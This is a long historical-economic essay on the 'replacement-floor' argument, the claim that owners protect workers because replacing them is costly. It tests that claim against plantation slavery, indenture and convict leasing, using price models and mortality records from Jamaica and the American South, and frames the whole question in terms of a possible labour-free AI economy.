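# When workers are cheap to replace: plantation records and human welfare in an economy without labour

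## What is the replacement-floor argument?

The replacement-floor argument is that whoever profits from a person's work will keep that person alive and fit, because losing the worker means paying for another. The replacement floor is the least care an owner or employer gives for this reason alone. Legislators, economists and defenders of slavery used versions of the argument from the seventeenth century to the American Civil War, mostly about enslaved people on plantations. Plantation history can also be used to test the argument, because planters differed in how easily they could bring in new workers.

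People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI may lead to a labour-free economy, in which machines can do almost all paid work for less than a human worker costs. An employer could then replace a worker with a machine and the computing capacity (compute) needed to run it. If that costs less than a person's food and housing, the employer has no self-interested reason to keep the person fit.

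### Plantations, slavery and indenture

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, most workers on plantations in the Americas, which were large estates that grew crops for export, were enslaved Africans and their descendants. Their owners could sell them, lend them or leave them in a will. Owners also had a claim on enslaved women's unborn children. A Virginia act of 1662, in the collection *Virginia Slave and Indenture Laws*, made every child "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". An owner who wanted another worker could therefore buy one or wait for an enslaved woman's child to grow up.

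In a survey for EH.net, the economist Jenny Bourne reports that slave traders forced about 12 million Africans westward between 1500 and 1900, and that about 10 million survived the journey. Many more died in seasoning, the first year or more after arrival. Only about 6 per cent of the captives who landed in the New World by 1808 came to North America. Most of the others went to Brazil and the Caribbean, mainly because of sugar. Cane juice spoils within a day or two of cutting, so each sugar estate had its own mill and boiling house, and at harvest people cut cane by day and fed the mill through the night. Bourne considers the tobacco and cotton work of the American South less gruelling. Sugar was also profitable enough for planters to keep buying captives, which makes the sugar islands the hardest test of the argument.

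Britain and the United States banned the import of captives in 1807 and 1808, and Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. Sugar planters then turned to indenture, a fixed-term labour contract, commonly for five years, that courts enforced with criminal penalties. More than a million people, most of them from India, went overseas on such contracts in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. English servants had earlier worked under indenture in colonial Virginia, where a 1643 law made runaways serve double the time they had missed. After the Civil War, the Southern states added convict leasing, hiring out prisoners to private employers who fed, housed and worked them.

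### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The owner profits from the worker's labour.
2. The worker's death or disability ends that profit.
3. A replacement costs the owner more than the care that would have kept the worker fit.
4. So an owner who follows his own interest will provide the care.

Planters clearly profited from labour, and a dead person cannot work. Whether the argument holds therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison of prices, a factual claim that may be true on one island and false on another.

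The Scottish philosopher David Hume showed how the replacement-floor argument could fail in *Of the Populousness of Ancient Nations* (1752). Some admirers of the ancient world thought slavery had made it more populous, because a master would encourage his slaves to have children, just as he bred cattle, to replace the old and infirm. Hume called the comparison shocking but pursued it. Farmers near a great city breed few cattle, because food, lodging and labour are expensive there, and instead buy grown animals from poorer country. Similarly, rearing a child in London until he could work would cost far more than buying one of the same age from Scotland or Ireland. If London had had slave owners, they would have discouraged pregnancies or destroyed the births, and gone on buying. Atticus, a Roman whose biographer praised him for rearing slaves at home, had most of his land in remote Epirus,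 where rearing was cheap. Some of Hume's ancient evidence is thin (part of it depends on Latin vocabulary), but he also cited the West Indian planters of his own time, who were usually reckoned to lose five per cent of their slaves a year unless they bought more.

Hume's example concerns children, but the same comparison applies to an adult's food, rest and medicine. Karl Marx extends it that far in the chapter on the working day in *Capital*, Volume 1, where he argues that once there is a trade in slaves, motives of economy become "reasons for racking to the uttermost the toil of the slave".

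The price comparison also assumes that whoever decides on the care bears the loss. In October 1669 the Virginia assembly passed an act on "the casuall killing of slaves". It cleared a master of felony if an enslaved person who resisted him died under punishment, on the ground that nobody could be presumed to "destroy his owne estate" out of malice. The act put the replacement-floor argument into law a century before the economists took it up, and applied it to people whom their owners' interest had already failed to keep alive. In 1705 the assembly ordered the public to pay the owner for every slave whom anyone killed in carrying out its new act, or whom the courts put to death, so for those deaths the owner no longer bore the loss that was meant to restrain him.

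### Adam Smith and the defenders of slavery

The best-known statement of the argument is in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book I, chapter 8, though Smith did not accept it. He reports that "it has been said" that a slave's wear and tear is at his master's expense and a free servant's is at his own. Smith replied that employers pay for the wear and tear of free workers too, because wages must be high enough, on average, for workers to raise as many new workers as employers demand. He thought free labour was cheaper because a free man manages his own upkeep, while the money for a slave's upkeep is managed by "a negligent master or careless overseer".

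That overseer is a problem for the argument even where the prices favour it. Looking after workers takes attention, and he may have little to gain from giving it. In *The Future of Slavery*, a short review of the economic literature, Robin Hanson notes that owners with a short horizon often worked people to death, and that distant ownership made this more common because local managers focused on immediate production.

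Smith's reply implies less protection for free workers than it may seem to. The wage that keeps up their numbers depends on demand for labour, and when food is short, he wrote, their numbers adjust by "destroying a great part of the children" of the poor. He had often heard of Highland mothers who bore twenty children and did not have two alive. He thought the labourer's condition was happiest while the economy grew, hard when it stood still and "miserable in the declining" state. The mechanism he describes supplies employers, over a generation, with about as many workers as they want, but it does not guarantee any particular family a living.

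Defenders of American slavery took up the half of the comparison that Smith had answered. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), George Fitzhugh argued that free labourers underbid one another for work, whereas no master would cut a slave's allowance in infancy or sickness, "for he might lose the slave by so doing". In *Cannibals All!* (1857), he wrote that because slaves were worth "near a thousand dollars a head", they would be "carefully and well provided for", while the free labourer must find work or starve, "yet no one is obliged to employ him". The book also maintains that hiring free workers was crueller than owning slaves, because the employer "neither protects nor governs them".

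These books are very weak evidence of how enslaved people lived. Fitzhugh was an advocate, and he also asserted that the slaves were all well fed and happy. His complaint about wage labour is harder to dismiss, since an employer who hires by the day loses almost nothing when a worker falls ill and another is waiting at the gate. But the loss is small because a replacement is available, and a planter with a slave ship in the harbour was in the same position as the factory owner. Fitzhugh's thousand dollars was the price of an enslaved worker in a country that had closed its ports to the slave trade half a century before.

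### Survival, welfare and guarantees

Fitzhugh also claimed that the slave "is taken care of, whether employed or not", but this does not follow from the price. His claim describes a guaranteed floor, a minimum of welfare that law, custom, ownership or political power secures for a person whether or not anyone wants their work. Virginia's act of 1705 set such a floor for indentured servants, at least on paper. Masters had to give them "wholesome and competent diet, clothing, and lodging", and the county court decided what that meant. A servant could appeal to such a rule even when the master stood to gain by withholding food.

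The replacement floor, by contrast, moves with the price of the person. According to Econlib's entry on American slavery, a prime field hand sold for more than $1,200 in the mid-1850s. Prices peaked when people were in their mid-to-late twenties, and a disabled or unreliable person sold for as much as 65 per cent less. Buyers were paying for future labour, so owners had less financial motive to look after people as they aged or were injured, which is when people need more care.

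Even at its strongest, the motive gives owners a reason to protect only what keeps a person working. Hume also noticed this, writing that owners had an interest "in the being at least, though not in the well-being" of the people they held. A man can cut cane with scars on his back, and a woman can pick cotton after a trader has taken her son. The enslaved population of the United States grew nearly fourfold between 1810 and 1860, almost entirely by births, so the South seems to support the argument if survival is the only test. But according to Econlib, owners used reward or force depending on which was cheaper, and on the plantations, where nearly three-quarters of enslaved people worked, that was generally force. After emancipation, the labour that freed people supplied fell by almost a third as women and children left the fields and the old stopped working, which gives some idea of how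 much of the earlier work had been against their will.

*One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) puts the point into a simple model. Let *r* be what an owner paid for a person's labour, including upkeep and the yearly cost of the purchase price, and let *c* be the cost, in money terms, of that labour and the conditions of slavery to the person who endured them. Owners based their decisions on *r* alone. Freeing one person therefore adds *c* − *r* to the economy as a whole, and the paper estimates that the total gain from freeing some four million people was equivalent to a 4 to 35 per cent rise in national productivity. The range is wide because *c* is hard to measure. The low figure is based on the extra pay that freed people required before they would work in gangs again, and the high figure on the value people place on avoiding a risk of death. Both measures put *c* well above *r*,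 so a person could have a high market price and still have a terrible life.

### Replaced, hired or not needed

How strong a conclusion the argument supports depends on the worker's situation. In the simplest case, an owner loses one worker and replaces them with another person. The outcome then depends entirely on the price and supply of people, and the premises above apply unchanged.

The situation is different when the person giving the orders has only hired the worker. In *State v. Mann: Lydia's Journey*, Sally Greene uses court and estate papers to reconstruct the life of Lydia, an enslaved woman who was hired out. Lydia was sixteen in 1822, when the North Carolina farmer who owned her died. Two years later his heirs divided the estate, and Lydia and a boy named Jerry went to a daughter of about fifteen, Elizabeth Jones. The family sold Jerry to even out the shares, and nothing more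 is known of him. Elizabeth's guardian, Josiah Small, hired Lydia out year after year. Hiring was by auction each 1 January, and the highest bidder got the person for twelve months and agreed to provide board and clothing. According to ANCHOR, an online history of North Carolina, most owners disliked the practice but followed it because it was profitable. Small's accounts for 1827 show payments for a midwife and a coffin, because Lydia had borne a child who died. Her hire for that year still brought the market rate.

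In 1828 she went to John Mann, a destitute old sea captain who could not have afforded to buy her. On 1 March 1829 she ran from a punishment and he shot at her. Small, on the owner's side, then pressed for a prosecution, and twelve slave-owning jurors convicted Mann of assault. The state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in *State v. Mann* (1829). Judge Thomas Ruffin's opinion listed "that all-powerful motive, the private interest of the owner" among the reasons courts did not need to interfere. But Mann was not the owner; he had paid for a year of Lydia's work and had no financial stake in her health after that. Ruffin did leave the owner free to sue a hirer for lasting damage, and Bourne finds that Southern law generally held employers far more liable for injuries to hired slaves than to free workers. However, such damages went to the owner, and a man fresh from debtors' prison probably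 had no money to pay them.

Like Mann, employers of indentured workers and leased convicts had no stake in the years after the contract ended. An owner could try to write that stake into the contract. Hume mentions an Athenian contract under which the man who took on Nicias's slaves paid an obolus a day for each, maintained them and kept up their number. The clause protected Nicias against loss, but the man could meet it by buying a new captive just as well as by keeping a slave alive.

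The replacement-floor argument assumes that the owner profits from the worker's labour, so it offers no protection to a person whose work nobody needs. The price of a replacement is irrelevant when the owner doesn't want one. Hume recalls that the elder Cato made it a maxim to sell his aged slaves at any price rather than feed them, and that other Romans left the old and sick to starve on an island in the Tiber. Fitzhugh seems to have noticed this problem. He credited the master's interest with protecting slaves in infancy and sickness, but for old age he appealed instead to the master's "feeling for his slave". Southern legislators trusted masters less, and by the 1830s most of their states had begun to restrict the freeing of slaves. Bourne explains that this was in part because owners who could free slaves at will had reason to release only those who could no longer earn their keep. Some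 states made the former owner post a bond against the cost of supporting the people he freed.

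## When does it pay an owner to use workers up?

Overwork and short rations pay when the extra output and the saved food are worth more than the cost of replacing the people who die. A simple model shows where that point lies. Suppose an owner has one working place, such as a position in a cane-cutting gang, and puts a new person in it whenever someone dies. His yearly profit from the place is

*R*(*e*) − *c* − *m*(*e*, *c*)*P* − *iP*

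*e* is how hard the owner makes the person work, *R* is the revenue from that work, and *c* is the cost of upkeep (food, clothing, shelter and medicine). *m* is the yearly chance that the person dies, which rises with harder work and falls with better upkeep. *P* is the replacement cost, which is the price of another worker plus the work lost while the position is empty and while the newcomer is ill or learning the job. The last term, *iP*, is the interest the owner could have earned on the money tied up in the person. Hornbeck and Logan used *c* for what slavery cost the enslaved person, but here it covers only the owner's spending, and no term in the formula measures the person's suffering.

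The owner has two decisions to make. Harder driving brings in more revenue but kills more people, so he increases it until the extra revenue just equals the extra deaths times *P*:

*R*′(*e*) = *P* × ∂*m*/∂*e*

The fraction on the right is the rise in the chance of death from slightly harder work. He also spends on upkeep until the last pound saves him exactly one pound of replacement and lost output:

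−*P* × ∂*m*/∂*c* = 1

The minus sign is there because more upkeep means fewer deaths. *P* multiplies the deaths in both conditions. If *P* halves, the owner will accept twice as many extra deaths for each extra pound of revenue. He will also stop buying food and medicine at a point where one more pound would save twice as many lives as it would have at the old stopping point.

### A worked example

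The figures here are invented. Under a milder regime, a place earns 20 a year, upkeep costs 6, and 3 per cent of the workers die each year. Under a harsher one, it earns 24, upkeep costs 5, and 8 per cent die. Before paying for replacements, the owner makes 14 per place from the milder regime and 19 from the harsher. But the harsher regime kills five more people in every hundred each year, which costs him an extra 0.05*P* per place, where *P* is the price of a replacement. The harsher regime is therefore more profitable only when *P* is below 100.

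| Replacement cost (*P*) | Yearly profit per place, milder regime | Yearly profit per place, harsher regime |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 150 | 9.5 | 7 |

The table leaves out interest because *iP* is the same under both regimes. The owner switches abruptly at 100 because there are only two regimes, but a real planter could adjust hours and rations in small steps.

On an estate of a hundred places, the harsher regime kills fifty more people over ten years. At *P* = 50, the owner would spend 2,500 replacing them and gain 5,000 from driving everyone harder and feeding them less. This is attrition, which means working people so hard, or feeding them so badly, that their number falls unless newcomers arrive. The Virginia assembly of 1669 presumed that nobody would destroy his own property out of malice, but this owner has a financial motive to do so.

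### Buying an adult or rearing a child

Hume's comparison between buying a worker and rearing one can be calculated the same way. Suppose raising a child costs 4 a year for fourteen years, and the owner could earn 10 per cent on his money elsewhere. He spends 56, but with the compound interest he gives up, the total cost is 4 × (1.1¹⁴ − 1)/0.1, or about 112. If he can buy an adult for 50, or even 100, he has no financial reason to want children born on the estate.

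The basic cost of 112 excludes what the owner spends on children who die. If four in ten die at the end of their first year, that spending raises the cost of each survivor to about 121. If they die at seven instead, the cost is about 161. Mothers' absence from the fields adds to this, since 10 of lost work around a birth grows to 38 by the time the child is fourteen. But if children's own labour covers their keep from their tenth birthday, the basic cost falls from 112 to about 93.

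An owner who has spent little on a baby has little financial reason to pay to save it. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, used this reasoning to explain a pattern that had puzzled Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, the economic historians whose data he relied on. In the American South, enslaved women died in childbirth less often than white women, yet enslaved infants died more often than white infants. A woman of childbearing age sold for about $400 to $500, and an infant for about a tenth of that. Barzel argued that a wealth-maximising owner would therefore spend up to the mother's price to save her, but only about $50 to save her baby. A free family might be willing to pay far more to save its own child, though a poor family could have trouble raising the money to save the mother.

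According to Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, Caribbean planters compared the cost of buying adult and adolescent Africans with that of rearing children, and before 1807 they regarded buying as necessary. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, concludes that raising a child generally cost a Jamaican planter more than buying a captive. An essay in History in Focus finds the same preference in prices, since slaveholders paid more for men than for women even though they would also have owned a woman's children. The price difference is suggestive, but planters may simply have expected more field work from men. Low birth numbers are also ambiguous evidence of what owners wanted, because Morgan attributes them largely to poor diet and the harsh routines of sugar work, which would have kept births down whatever the planters preferred.

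A grown person could sell for less than the cost of raising one. The historian Philip Curtin calculated that this was true even in Africa, where rearing a child to fourteen cost significantly more than buying a grown captive. Khan (2022), in *The Labor Productivity Differential Between the West Indies and West Africa*, doubts the calculation because Curtin used the prices of provisions sold to slave ships, and those prices included the cost of hauling and loading the food. The objection is a good one and may lower the African figure considerably. But captors did not have to recover the cost of raising a captive, because the captive's family had already borne it without compensation. Khan adds that workers without children left their owners a larger surplus, since none of their output went to feeding children.

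### What moves the result

The interest rate does not affect the comparison between the two regimes, but it greatly affects the cost of rearing. In the example, bringing up a child costs about 78 at 5 per cent interest, 112 at 10 per cent and 162 at 15 per cent. A planter deep in debt at high rates would therefore buy workers where a richer neighbour might rear them. High interest also reduces the present cost to the owner of working someone to death over several years. If overwork kills a twenty-year-old at thirty, a replacement costing 150 at that point is equivalent to 92 today at 5 per cent and 58 at 10 per cent.

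Crop prices affect both an owner's earnings and the cost of replacing workers. If the crop price rises by half, the milder regime earns 30 and the harsher one 36, and the harsher regime now pays at any replacement cost below 140. An owner facing a *P* of 120 would therefore switch from the milder regime to the harsher one. Planters who want more workers will also bid up *P*, which favours the milder regime, but *P* will not rise much if slave ships can bring more captives at about the old price. Something like this happened in Jamaica in the 1790s, after the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the rival French colony, rose in revolt and destroyed its plantation economy. Jamaican planters had begun trying to encourage births, but Sheridan finds that high profits defeated the effort, because planters could earn those profits only by bringing in large numbers of Africans.

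A shortage of workers does not necessarily protect them either. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) models employers who can use force on workers who might otherwise find something better. When labour becomes scarce, output is worth more, which gives employers a reason to use more force, but workers' alternatives also improve, which makes force less effective. Coercion rises only if the first effect is larger. Under slavery, the law closed off most alternatives, so the model gives little reason to expect that scarcity made owners gentler.

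The supply of captives matters more directly, because the owner responds to the price he pays himself, whatever the full cost. If the government covers half of a price of 120, his *P* is 60 and the harsher regime pays. War can also act as a subsidy, when an army takes prisoners for its own reasons and sells them cheaply. If the port closes, the price of an adult can rise until a buyer only just breaks even. In the example, with interest at 10 per cent, that price is about 108, where the 14 a year from the milder regime exactly covers interest and replacement. A closed port would therefore lead this owner to choose milder treatment, but only just, and if the crop were worth a little less, it would not change his choice.

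All of this assumes that the person who sets the pace of work also bears the whole loss when a worker dies. *Life in the Gulag*, a 1985 article on property rights, argues that a slave owner had an interest in keeping a slave alive because he had a claim on both what the person produced and what the person would sell for. Someone who has paid 50 for five years of labour has much less to lose. By the last year only about 10 of that is still at risk, so his effective *P* falls as the contract runs down, and he has less reason to care whether the worker survives.

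Managers paid by the crop have even less reason to hold back. A manager who receives 5 per cent of revenue and pays nothing towards replacements earns 1 per place under the milder regime and 1.2 under the harsher. He therefore does better by choosing the harsher regime even at *P* = 150, when it costs the owner 2.5 a year per place. In the model, he increases the work until *R*′(*e*) is zero, so the price of a person does not affect his decision. Unlike Smith's careless overseer, who would do harm by neglect, this manager could do harm while being careful. An owner close enough to find out how people had died could fine him for each death.

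### What a high price protects

Suppose *P* is very high and the owner runs the estate himself. By the condition for upkeep, he will pay for anything that reduces deaths by enough to cover its cost. If revenue in the model can also depend on upkeep, he will pay for food that makes people stronger. But he has no reason to pay for a day of rest that neither prolongs a life nor improves the next day's work. A punishment that causes terrible pain but no lasting injury costs him almost nothing, whatever the value of *P*.

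Barzel also assumed an owner who cares only about wealth, and compared him with a free worker. A free person stops work when rest becomes worth more to him than another hour's pay. An owner gets nothing from his workers' rest, so he keeps them working until they are so tired that another hour produces only enough to cover the extra food it requires. People need to eat more to work this hard, and Barzel compared a slaveholder who starved his workers to "a truck owner who deprived his truck of gasoline". Fogel and Engerman had found that enslaved people consumed at least 10 per cent more calories than free people, which they took as a sign of fairly good treatment. Barzel accepted the figure but disputed what it showed, because harder work would require more food however people were treated.

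Barzel found the same logic in smaller details. Owners gave people food and clothing in kind, and tried hard to keep them from buying whiskey, because people who could spend money freely might not spend it on things that maintained their capacity to work. Some owners threatened to whip anyone who came to the field unwashed, so they enforced even cleanliness, which is good for health, by violence. Other scholars disputed many of Fogel and Engerman's findings, and Barzel conceded that his own tests had less power than he would have liked, since it was hard to find evidence independent of the facts that had suggested his hypotheses. But his logical point doesn't depend on the numbers, because owners can feed a workforce well and still treat it very badly.

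*Optimal food allocation in a slave economy* (Rees, Komlos, Long and colleagues, 2003) extends the analysis of food to a whole life. In its model, the owner chooses a ration for each age to maximise his own wealth. What a child eats determines how much work the adult can do, so feeding children is an investment that pays off years later. An owner who buys only adults does not have to make this investment. The best ration depends on the price of food and the value of the person's work. A hungry child gets more to eat when the crop is valuable and less when food is expensive, because the child's hunger matters to the owner only through its effect on his wealth.

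Food and medicine keep people able to work, but an owner also has to make them work. In *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*, Canarella and Tomaske (1975) write the labour an owner obtains as *L* = *G*(*F*, *B*)*S*, where *F* is force, *B* is what they call bribes, and *S* is the number of people he holds. With *S* fixed, he chooses the mix of violence and reward that yields the most profit. They left deaths out of the formula because they saw no evidence that Southern planters systematically starved people or worked them to death. They added that a model should include this possibility where slaves were cheap because war or political oppression supplied them, or where someone else subsidised the cost of force. *P* is low in those conditions, so we can't learn much from their results about a sugar island that slave ships still supplied.

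The profit from violence also depends on the kind of work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes jobs that mainly need effort from jobs that mainly need care. Pain and close supervision can extract effort, but a frightened or angry person works carelessly and may damage things on purpose. For careful work, owners therefore relied more on ordinary rewards, including the prospect of freedom. The risk to the owner depended on the value of the property a worker could ruin. Fenoaltea estimates this at about $200 per enslaved person on American plantations, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. In a Roman vineyard, by Fenoaltea's figures, the improvements each worker tended had cost about five times the worker's price. The vineyard owner had good reason not to antagonize the people who pruned his vines, even if he could replace them cheaply.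 Cane cutters had much less of this protection because they could do much less damage.

Violence can also pay when it kills someone valuable. Barzel uses the uniform daily quota to explain why a wealth-maximising owner would let a person die of exhaustion. If an overseer set each person's task according to strength, everyone would have a reason to hide how strong they were. A uniform quota removes that reason, but a weaker person may die trying to meet it, and the others see this happen. Barzel also cites slave caravans in Africa, where captors usually killed people who fell behind so that nobody else would pretend to be unable to walk. In both cases the owner loses *P*, but fear makes the others work or march harder. A higher *P* makes these deaths more expensive for him but doesn't rule them out.

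These models also assume that people produce more than they eat. Fenoaltea notes in passing that if labour were so abundant that its product did not exceed subsistence, there would be "no point to owning men", and the problem of how to motivate them would not arise. In the formula, *R* would then be no greater than *c*. When a worker died, the owner would save the cost of the worker's food and would not pay anything for a replacement.

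## Did people die faster where replacements could be imported?

If cheap replacements led owners to use people up, enslaved populations should have shrunk where slave ships kept arriving. The totals broadly fit this. Jamaica imported about 750,000 captives, yet it had just over 300,000 Black inhabitants when slavery ended there in 1838. North America imported about 427,000, and its Black population in 1865 was more than ten times that number. In a study published in 2000, the historian Michael Tadman estimates that enslaved populations in the Caribbean and Brazil commonly lost about 20 per cent a decade because deaths exceeded births. In the United States before the Civil War, natural increase added about 25 per cent a decade.

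Merchants also resold some of the captives they landed in Jamaica to Spanish colonies. Sheridan uses import duty records to count 828,185 people landed between 1702 and 1808, of whom 634,588 stayed. Over the eighteenth century, about 575,000 newcomers joined the island's enslaved population, but it grew by only about 250,000, so deaths outnumbered births by roughly 325,000. The total number of deaths was higher, because many children born on the island also died there.

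The rest of the British Caribbean had a similar record. Burnard (2023), in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, estimates that about two million enslaved people arrived during the eighteenth century and that the enslaved population in 1800 was 591,000. Births accounted for only 16 per cent of additions to the enslaved population in the first decade of the century and 31 per cent in the last, and slave ships brought the rest.

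Brazil received about 3.6 million captives, more than any other country, according to an estimate by Philip Curtin that Sheridan reproduces in *Doctors and Slaves* (1985). Traders kept supplying Brazil and Cuba until about 1870. The French colony of Saint-Domingue had some 455,000 enslaved people in 1790, on 792 sugar estates, 2,810 coffee plantations and other properties. In 1800 most enslaved people in Brazil and the French and British Caribbean had been born in Africa, whereas most of those in North America had been American-born since about 1740. An African-born majority after more than a century of slavery suggests that few children survived, although a recent surge in arrivals could also explain it.

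In North America, births among enslaved people exceeded deaths from about 1710, almost a century before the United States closed its ports to the slave trade. Planters in Virginia could still buy Africans for much of that time, and the population grew anyway. So an open port was not enough on its own to make a population shrink.

### Deaths and births

A population can grow even when many people die. Tadman cites the economic historian Richard Steckel, who found that 46 per cent of enslaved children born alive in the American South died before they were fifteen, compared with 28 per cent of white Southern children. Overworked and underfed mothers had babies who typically weighed less than 5.5 pounds, and at least 11 per cent of births were stillbirths. The enslaved population grew because women had so many children that births still exceeded deaths.

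Stanley Engerman found that around 1830 there were about 50 births a year per thousand enslaved people in the United States and only about 23 in Jamaica. The death rates were much closer, at 20 to 30 per thousand in the United States and 26 in Jamaica. By then, no slave ships had come to Jamaica for more than twenty years, so these rates leave out new arrivals, who had died soonest.

Curtin thought that perhaps a third of newly landed captives died during seasoning. Estimates from the time vary. Charles Leslie, writing about Jamaica in 1740, put the loss at almost half, while the planter and historian Edward Long admitted to a quarter within eighteen months. Estate records are better evidence than either man's impression. On the Codrington plantations in Barbados, 43 per cent of the Africans whom the managers bought between 1741 and 1746 died within three years. Worthy Park, a Jamaican sugar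 estate, bought 144 people in 1792 and more the following year, and almost a quarter of them died during their three years of seasoning. From 1792 to 1796 the estate recorded 137 deaths and 48 births.

David Collins, a doctor and planter on St Vincent, listed six causes of these deaths: illness from the voyage, the change of climate, unfamiliar or insufficient food, labour, harsh treatment and suicide. He considered labour the most frequent cause. James Grainger, a physician on St Kitts, had written in 1764 that making a newcomer hoe alongside a seasoned gang was murder. Both men advised planters to introduce newcomers to field work gradually.

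By the logic of the replacement floor, planters should hardly have needed the advice, since an owner who lost a person in the first year had paid the whole price for almost no work. But many planters bought at crop time, when they needed labour, and put people straight into the fields. They also bought on credit. Sheridan notes that merchants commonly gave planters a long time to pay, so a person could die before the planter had paid. The planter still owed the debt, but it was a weaker restraint when he needed to get that year's crop in.

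### Dearer captives

The price of captives rose in the second half of the eighteenth century, which should have given planters more reason to keep people alive. Historians disagree about whether survival improved. Sheridan estimates that Jamaica's natural decrease was 3.6 per cent a year in the early eighteenth century and almost as much in the decades before 1750, then slowed to 2.7 per cent in the third quarter and 2.0 per cent in the last. He attributes part of the improvement to better food, housing and medical care, and part to the growing proportion of women and of island-born people.

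Burnard, by contrast, finds that the rate of natural decrease rose. In Jamaica it went from 2.5 per cent a year in 1726–50 to 3.4 per cent in 1751–75, and in Barbados from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent. In the Windward Islands, which Britain acquired in 1763, it was 11.3 per cent. Sugar was getting cheaper while captives were getting more expensive, and Burnard argues that planters compensated by driving people harder, especially women. Sugar output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810. If he is right, treatment worsened as replacement costs rose, the reverse of what the replacement-floor argument predicts.

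Neither trend is certain, because historians calculate natural decrease by subtracting the change in population from the number of people imported, so any error in the census or customs records affects the result. Sheridan puts Jamaica's enslaved population at 115,000 in 1750 and 200,000 in 1775, with about 167,000 people imported and kept there in between. Those totals imply about 82,000 more deaths than births, or roughly 2.1 per cent a year rather than 2.7. The import records also conflict. One official return for 1775 lists 7,663 captives staying in Jamaica, while another lists 13,870.

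Burnard treats natural decrease as a measure of how hard planters drove people, but it also depends on how many of those people had just arrived. A new colony importing many captives would have a very high death rate even if its planters were no harsher than those elsewhere. This probably explains some of the Windward figure.

It's also hard to say how expensive captives were compared with the work they did. In 1773 Spanish buyers in Jamaica offered £38 sterling each for the first choice of captives, a price a local dealer thought too low. The island exported goods worth about £1,437,000 in 1774, or about £7 for each enslaved person. On York, a Jamaican sugar estate, 68 per cent of enslaved people in 1778 were between fifteen and forty-four. If that was typical of the island, exports were between £10 and £11 a year for each enslaved person of that age, and £38 equalled about three and a half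 years of exports per person.

This rough figure makes the purchase look more profitable than it was, because export earnings also had to cover land, mills, livestock and food. Khan prefers to measure output by what planters paid to hire enslaved workers by the day, reasoning that a hirer would pay about as much as the work was worth. But planters hired mostly for planting and harvest, when a day's work was worth most, so hire rates tend to overstate a person's output over a year. Khan uses them as an upper limit and still concludes that the extra output from moving people to the West Indies did not cover the costs of transport and of the deaths, so the trade could be profitable for planters while making the world as a whole poorer.

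William Dickson, a former secretary to the governor of Barbados, believed that people did less than seven years of productive hard labour after an owner bought them. At 1773 prices, seven years would have been long enough for many planters to recover what they had paid, but a death during seasoning would have been a clear loss. Captives later cost more, averaging £45 in Jamaica in 1792–95 and £58 in 1796–99. Sheridan nevertheless finds that planters imported more people in the 1790s than in any earlier decade, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue had raised the price of sugar and coffee.

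For a few years during the American War of Independence, replacements were hard to get at any price. Ships landed 18,400 captives in Jamaica in 1776 and only 3,267 in 1780. The war also disrupted food supplies from North America, and hurricanes struck the island in five of the seven years from 1780 to 1786. Famine and disease reportedly killed some 15,000 enslaved people. This is an imperfect test, because the slave trade revived in the 1780s while the hunger continued. Still, a strong motive to keep people alive was not enough. Planters had planted so much land with cane that they relied on food from abroad, and when it failed to arrive they could not feed the people they held.

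### Did planters choose to buy rather than rear?

A House of Commons committee asked witnesses this question in 1790. Robert Jackson, a doctor who had practised in Jamaica, said that overseers more often wore people out with work and relied on the slave market to replace them than worked them moderately and kept up their numbers through births. He said this was because imported captives could work at once, while children might die and would bring in nothing for years. Captain Hall, a naval officer, had found that owners in Barbados and the Leeward Islands considered it a misfortune to have pregnant women on an estate. He said it was not unusual for them to give away a child of two "as you would a puppy from a litter". Henry Coor, a millwright who had spent fifteen years in Jamaica, had often heard the overseers of absent owners say they would rather the children died.

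These witnesses testified during a campaign to abolish the slave trade, and most of what they reported was hearsay. But the planters' side agreed that estates depended on imports. James Tobin, a sugar merchant and former planter, insisted that births could not maintain the workforce and put much of the blame on enslaved women, whom he accused of promiscuity, abortion and neglect. Jackson had heard mothers say they wished their children dead, or never born, rather than watch them punished every day. He did not think these women lacked affection for their children.

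Some owners did try to raise more children. Richard Beckford, leaving Jamaica in 1754, told his agents to provide warm houses for women in childbirth and not to send them back to work too soon. In Barbados, Philip Gibbes gave mothers money and time off, starting at half a day a month and rising to half a day a week for a woman with four children. He also suggested giving the children small versions of field tools as toys. Collins argued that better food and care would pay for themselves, but conceded that the change would be difficult on an estate in debt. Many estates were in debt. In 1792 the Jamaican assembly reported that over twenty years 177 estates had gone to pay their owners' debts, and that creditors held another 92.

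Tadman doubts that most sugar planters had a policy against births. In the British West Indies a one-year-old sold for about 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a grown man, much the same proportion as in the United States. Since babies had monetary value, he argues, most owners would have welcomed them. He also distrusts the evidence that enslaved people in Jamaica were uninterested in children, because it comes from slave owners who wanted to shift the blame for the deaths.

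The price of infants is good evidence that owners did not generally want babies dead. But the price was so low that, as Barzel argued about the American South, owners had little reason to spend money on saving one. If a man cost £58, a one-year-old would have been worth between £3 and £6, which would not have paid for many weeks of a mother's absence from the cane fields. That price also applies only to a child who had survived the first year. Tetanus killed many babies within nine days of birth, and John Castles, a doctor in Grenada, thought that a third of the infants on the estates he attended died within a month. An owner could be pleased by a birth, yet refuse to lighten the mother's work beforehand and buy an adult if the child died. Sheridan considers the low cost of captives probably the chief reason that deaths exceeded births, and such neglect would have been enough to cause this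 without any rule against pregnancy.

### Disease, breastfeeding and the shortage of women

Curtin emphasised disease. Captives had no resistance to many of the infections they met in the Americas, and those who survived were often too ill to have children. Because captives were cheap, planters bought many of them, mostly men, which kept the death rate high and births low. Once a colony stopped expanding, it would import fewer people, more of its inhabitants would be island-born and female, and births would eventually overtake deaths.

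This explains the deaths during seasoning better than any other account. It explains the difference between regions less well, because Africans landed in Virginia also met unfamiliar diseases. The historian Barry Higman also found that the island-born population on some Jamaican plantations and in some parishes did not grow as Curtin had assumed it would.

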